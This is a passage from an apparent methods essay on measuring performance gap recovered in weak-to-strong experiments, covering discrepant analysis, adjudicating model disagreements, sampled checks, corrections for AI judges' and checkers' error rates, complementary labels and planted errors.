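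To see why, suppose that 100 of 1,000 people are infected. Culture detects 80 of them. The DNA test detects 90, including 18 of the 20 that culture missed, and gives no false positives. A perfect third test then rechecks everyone who was positive on the DNA test but negative on culture.

| Estimated sensitivity of the DNA test | Culture gives no false positives | Culture gives 9 false positives |
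|---|---|---|
| Scored against culture | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| After discrepant analysis | 91.8% | 84.1% |
| Truth | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Discrepant analysis leaves out infections that both tests missed, which makes the DNA test look more sensitive than it is. It also counts culture's false positives as infections that the DNA test missed, which has the opposite effect. Its estimate is closer to the truth than culture's in the second column and further from it in the first. A researcher who doesn't know how often culture gives false positives can't tell which column applies.

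The changes can be large. *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, an evaluation of a laboratory's own DNA test, reports that after researchers resolved the discrepant samples, the test's specificity rose from 88.6% to 93.6% and the share of its positive results that were correct rose from 71.0% to 84.3%. Some of that improvement is probably real, but resolving discrepant samples this way could hardly have lowered either figure.

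The FDA recommends running the best available test as a third test on all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, then using formulas that account for the sampling. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues list several published variants, but say more research is needed on whether these remove the bias when the third test is imperfect.

### Adjudicating disagreements between models

PGR is easier to estimate than sensitivity because it uses only differences in accuracy. If the student and the ceiling give the same answer to an item, they are both right or both wrong, so the item adds nothing to the difference between them, whatever its true label. Likewise, in the FDA's example, the new test was right in eight of the nine disagreements and the old test in one. That lead of seven equals the difference between their totals of 212 and 205 correct results.

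Researchers can therefore choose items by comparing the models with one another instead of with the reference labels. To test for super-recovery, they need to adjudicate only the items on which the student and the ceiling differ. For PGR, they need to adjudicate every item on which the supervisor, the student and the ceiling do not all agree.

In a constructed two-way test of 2,000 items, the student and the ceiling disagree on 160. The reference labels match the ceiling on 90 of these and the student on 70, so the student appears to be 1.0 point behind. Adjudicators then examine all 160 and find the student right on 95 and the ceiling right on 65. This puts the student 1.5 points ahead, with a p-value of about 0.02 from the exact paired test.

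Suppose the adjudicators overturned 35 of the 90 labels that favoured the ceiling and 10 of the 70 that favoured the student. A researcher who rechecked only the student's apparent mistakes would have found the 35 and missed the 10. The student's lead would have been 105 to 55, or 2.5 points, which is one point too high.

To calculate PGR, the researchers also need the 400 items on which the supervisor disagrees with both large models. The next table groups all 560 disputed items by which model differs from the other two.

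| Model that differs | Items | Reference label favours it | Adjudicators favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 400 | 100 | 80 |
| Student | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| Ceiling | 100 | 55 | 40 |

According to the adjudicators, the student beats the supervisor by 320 to 80 in the first row and 35 to 25 in the second, a net gain of 250 items. The ceiling gains 240 items in the first row and loses 20 in the third, a net gain of 220. The PGR is therefore 250/220 = 1.14, compared with 190/210 = 0.90 on the reference labels. The other 1,440 items need no adjudication. However, if the ceiling was trained on faulty labels, it remains a poor ceiling unless it is retrained.

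The adjudicators should see neither the reference label nor which model gave which answer. An adjudicator who sees the reference label may defer to it when the choice is close, as GPT-5.4 sometimes did in Land and Bikel's audit. One who hopes for super-recovery may favour the student's answers. Researchers can show the two answers in random order and mix in some unanimous items, so that the adjudicators can't assume every item is disputed.

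Masking the earlier results during a recheck prevents favouritism, but it does not correct a bad choice of items to recheck. *Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting*, a chlamydia study in Fiji, masked the initial results when retesting discrepant samples but did no further testing where the first two results agreed, so it could not find infections that both tests missed.

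Some items will remain undecided. Dropping them can bias the comparison, because the models may differ most on hard items. For unclear medical results, the FDA suggests calculating the scores twice, counting them first as positive and then as negative. Evaluators can do the same with two models by counting every undecided item first for one model and then for the other. If the adjudicators favour the student on 88 items and the ceiling on 60 but cannot decide 12, the student's lead is between 0.8 and 2.0 points. If an item is undecided because both answers are acceptable, it should count as a tie.

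### Checking a sample

When there are too many disputed items to check them all, researchers can divide them into groups, check a random sample from each and weight the results by group size. Suppose they can check only 80 of 160 disputed items. They check 60 of the 90 on which the reference label favours the ceiling and overturn 23 of those labels. They also check 20 of the 70 on which it favours the student and overturn 3.

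Each item in the first sample stands for 90/60 = 1.5 items, and each item in the second for 70/20 = 3.5. The estimated numbers of overturned labels are therefore 34.5 and 10.5. That puts the student ahead 94 to 66, or by 1.4 points, close to the result of the full check. Counting the 80 verdicts without these weights would give a 40 to 40 tie, because the sample contains too many items that counted for the ceiling under the reference labels.

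Adjudicating only 80 of the 160 items raises the standard error of the lead from 0.63 points to about 0.85. A lead of 1.4 points is then no longer significant.

Estimating each model's accuracy also requires checking a sample of the unanimous items. If the adjudicators check 144 of the 1,440 and find that all three models are wrong on 6, they can estimate that all three are wrong on 60 of the full set. The student is then right on 1,380 unanimous items and 415 disputed ones, for an accuracy of 0.90.

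Choi and colleagues tested how best to divide a limited number of checks. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions by the model's stated confidence, which did not have to be accurate because it served only to form the groups. With 200 checks spread equally across the groups, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points. Checking each group in proportion to its size reduced this to 2.5. An ideal allocation, which also favours groups where right and wrong answers are most evenly mixed, reduced it only to 2.4. In these simulations, the benchmark's answer key replaced human checkers, so the method estimated agreement with the key, including any errors in it.

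### Correcting for a checker's error rates

A cheaper checker, such as a crowd worker or an AI judge, can cover far more items but makes more mistakes. If researchers know its error rates, they can correct for them on average. Let *q* be the share of a model's answers that the checker accepts, *s* the share of right answers it accepts and *f* the share of wrong ones. Solving the earlier formula for the model's accuracy gives

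accuracy = (q − f) / (s − f)

For example, if a judge accepts 90% of right answers, 20% of wrong ones, and 69% of a student's answers overall, the student's accuracy is (0.69 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 0.70.

As shown earlier, PGR needs no such correction if the judge has the same two rates for all three models. The correction matters when the rates differ, for example because the student's mistakes are harder for the judge to catch than the supervisor's. Researchers then have to estimate s and f separately for each model, which takes three sets of human labels.

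Measuring a judge's error rates often takes more human labels than using the judge saves. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, which made 56 pairs of judge and judged. For each pair, they compared the number of human labels needed to measure the judge's error rates with the number needed to measure the judged model's accuracy directly, with the same precision. Using a judge required fewer human labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, and in none on a benchmark of questions with images. Even the count of six is optimistic, because the calculation leaves out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to test the judge on.

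A judge's overall accuracy predicted its usefulness poorly. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as a direct check. When a model is usually right, a judge can score high accuracy by accepting almost every answer, but its verdicts then give little information about which answers are wrong. This problem is probably common in weak-to-strong experiments where the student is already good.

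### Combining a small check with many cheap labels

*Prediction-powered inference* uses error-prone labels on every item and careful labels on a random sample. The estimate is the average score on the error-prone labels, plus the average change in score when careful labels replace them in the sample. Unlike the previous correction, it needs no separate estimates of the error rates. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the reference labels can serve as the error-prone ones. The weighted check of 80 items was a calculation of this kind. The student's lead was −1.0 on the reference labels, and the check added 2.4, giving a corrected lead of 1.4.

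The method works well when the reference labels are mostly right, because adjudication then changes few scores. In a constructed test of 2,000 items, the student's true accuracy is 0.85 and 5% of the reference labels are wrong at random. Adjudicating 300 random items and ignoring the rest would estimate the student's accuracy with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. Combining the same 300 with all 2,000 reference labels reduces the standard error to 1.4 points. Reaching that with adjudicated items alone would take about 630 of them.

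Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, tried to improve estimates from very small samples. Their method jointly estimates how often a model's replies fail, how often an AI judge catches the failures, and how often the judge raises false alarms. With few human labels, such estimates can drift to implausible values, so the method keeps the judge's two rates within ranges calculated from the human-labelled sample. For instance, if the judge caught 16 of 20 known failures, the estimated catch rate must lie between about 0.67 and 0.87.

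These ranges are 75% intervals, so the true rate will fairly often lie outside them. Shen and colleagues accept some bias to reduce random variation. Their estimates had a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than that of other methods, or up to about 30% lower when they also grouped items by the judge's confidence. These figures correspond to reductions of up to about 5% and 16% in the typical size of an error. The estimates improved most with the fewest human labels, when researchers most need the gains, but the improvements are too small to replace additional checks.

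Another option is to use many judges. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, asked whether researchers should keep only the most accurate ones. On four benchmarks of paired replies, Li combined the judges' votes into a probability and used half of the labelled pairs to adjust it to match how often the panel was right. On all four benchmarks, the full panel predicted the labels in the other half better than the five most accurate judges did. A weak judge's dissent can show that a pair is difficult, and a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, once the panel has learned to reverse its votes. Without the adjustment, dropping weak judges sometimes helped.

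Li treated the benchmarks' labels as true, so the panel learned to predict the recorded answers, which may not be correct. On RewardBench 2, the full panel's negative log-likelihood, a penalty for giving the recorded answer a low probability, was only 0.006. If 1% of those labels were wrong, far fewer than the 10% that Land and Bikel flagged, the panel would have to give the wrong labels an average probability above one half to score 0.006. A panel meant to correct the reference labels should therefore be calibrated on adjudicated labels.

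### Experts who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no available expert can answer a question, but several can each rule out one option. A heart specialist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, showed how to estimate accuracy from such judgments, which they call complementary labels.

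For each question with K options, the researchers pick one option at random and ask the specialist in that field whether it is correct. If the answer is no, they record whether the model avoided that option. A model that is right always avoids it. A model that is wrong has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, so it has a 1/(K − 1) chance of having chosen the one ruled out. If the model avoids the ruled-out option on a share *q* of questions, then

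accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out answer 95% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85. Researchers can calculate PGR without this conversion by putting the three values of q directly into the formula. Subtracting one model's accuracy from another's removes the constant K − 2, and the factor K − 1 cancels in the ratio.

Each "no" contains much less information than a full answer. Matching the precision of ordinary labels takes 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy times as many complementary labels. That is about 3.4 times as many for the four-option example, and 71 times as many for a task with 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time. Yin and colleagues saw this loss of precision on Japanese financial reports, where the model had to choose a company's industry from 16 options. On the small version of the dataset, the estimate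 from complementary labels had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.

In the larger test on medical abstracts, the model's estimated accuracy was 68.8% with complementary labels and 70.4% with ordinary labels. Yin and colleagues made the complementary labels from the benchmarks' answer keys, so the experiments did not include specialists' mistakes. The formula would multiply those mistakes. If 2% of the ruled-out options were correct, a perfect model on a four-option test would appear to be 94% accurate.

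The method also requires a fixed list of options. It doesn't help with items that have only two options, such as comparisons of two replies, because ruling out one answer is the same as choosing the other.

### When the adjudicators are wrong

All these corrections assume that some set of careful labels is true. But weak-to-strong research is meant to prepare for systems that people cannot fully check. The disputed items are also likely to be harder than the rest of the test, so an adjudicator's accuracy on typical items may be a poor estimate of their accuracy on the disputed ones.

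Random mistakes by adjudicators make differences look smaller. If the student is really right on 95 of the 160 items where it and the ceiling disagree, and the ceiling is right on the other 65, adjudicators who are right 80% of the time, whichever model is right, would favour the student by about 89 to 71. The student's lead would shrink from 1.5 points to 0.9 and probably no longer be statistically significant. If the adjudicators were equally accurate on all the disputed items, PGR would stay the same on average, just as it does with random errors in the reference labels.

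Mistakes that the adjudicators share with the original labellers are more dangerous. If the ceiling has learned the same mistaken habit, the adjudicators might wrongly favour it on 30 of the 95 items, making the verdict 95 to 65 for the ceiling, with the same p-value of 0.02. Masking would not help, because the adjudicators would honestly prefer the wrong answers. Their agreement with the reference labels would also look like confirmation.

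Choi and colleagues show that researchers can correct for human checkers' errors if they know how often the checkers accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. The correction has the same form as the one for AI judges. If those rates are unknown, one human verdict per answer is generally not enough to determine a model's accuracy. Checking more answers would not help, because the uncertainty comes from the checkers.

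Adjudicators are more useful if they have information that the labellers lacked. For the dental X-rays, that was a separately read three-dimensional scan. For science questions, it could be a textbook, an experiment or an hour to work on the question instead of a minute. In *A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system*, a study of a test for sexually transmitted infections, a third test settled 52 discrepant results, 34 of them in favour of the new test, but it used the same DNA preparation from each sample. If a preparation had lost the bacteria's DNA, the third test could have missed the infection as well.

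### Answers that a program can check

In some tasks, a program can adjudicate the labels. It can recalculate the cost of a carriage ride, run a piece of code on test inputs, search a chess position for longer or verify a formal proof. These checks take little effort and don't require a person to understand the answer, so researchers can apply them to every test item and also to the ceiling's training labels.

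The program still checks only a formal version of the question. It cannot determine whether the price of the carriage should double every hour or only once, and code can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. Using a chess engine that accepts any winning move changes the task as well as the labels, because it may mark a student correct for a move that the original puzzle did not reward.

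These tasks are especially useful for measuring how much human labels distort PGR. Researchers could ask people to label mathematics solutions without seeing the computed answers, then train the supervisor and the ceiling on those labels. Scoring all three models against both the human and the computed labels would give two PGRs for the same experiment. A second ceiling, trained on the computed labels, would show how much the human errors weakened the first.

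### Planted errors

Checkable tasks also let researchers test the correction methods. They can start from labels that a program has verified, change some on purpose, and see whether a method recovers the PGR they calculated from the original labels. If a latent class model's estimate is off by 0.3 on such a test, researchers should place little trust in it on data where the true PGR is unknown.

Planted errors can also be used to measure how accurate adjudicators are. In a constructed example, adjudicators overturn 80% of the planted errors and 2% of the correct labels. In the real audit, the same people overturn 9.8% of the labels. Correcting for the adjudicators' 80% and 2% rates gives the true share of wrong labels, (0.098 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02) = 0.10.

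This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Randomly changed labels are probably too easy to spot, both for people and for methods that rely on independent errors. Burns and colleagues found that students also filter out random errors more easily than a supervisor's mistakes. It would be more realistic to plant errors by a rule, such as marking the longer solution as correct, or to copy a small model's wrong answers. Researchers should plant the errors in the training labels as well as the test labels, since otherwise the ceiling model can't learn them.

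### How far this applies to preferences

In preference data, a program can check some of the reasons for preferring a reply but not the preference itself. It can run the code in two replies or check a date against a database. If one reply is accurate but unhelpful and the other is useful but contains a small mistake, people still have to decide which is better.

Planting errors is also harder, because it requires pairs whose correct label is already known. Researchers could reverse the labels of pairs on which twenty people had all made the same choice. Adjudicators would probably catch most of these errors, but that would be weak evidence of how well they catch errors in pairs on which people disagree. Deliberately writing a worse reply is no more reliable, because a reply with a planted error can still be the better of the two, as often happened in RM-Bench.

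Adjudicating disagreements between models transfers more easily, provided that researchers first decide whose preferences count. They could show each of the 160 disputed pairs to ten new people from the chosen group and use the majority's choice instead of one expert's answer. This would remove much of the randomness of a single labeller's choice and show which model better predicts what the group prefers. It would not remove a preference for longer replies that the whole group shares. Asking people to check the facts before choosing might weaken that preference, but the test would then measure informed preferences, whereas the ceiling model was trained on quick ones.
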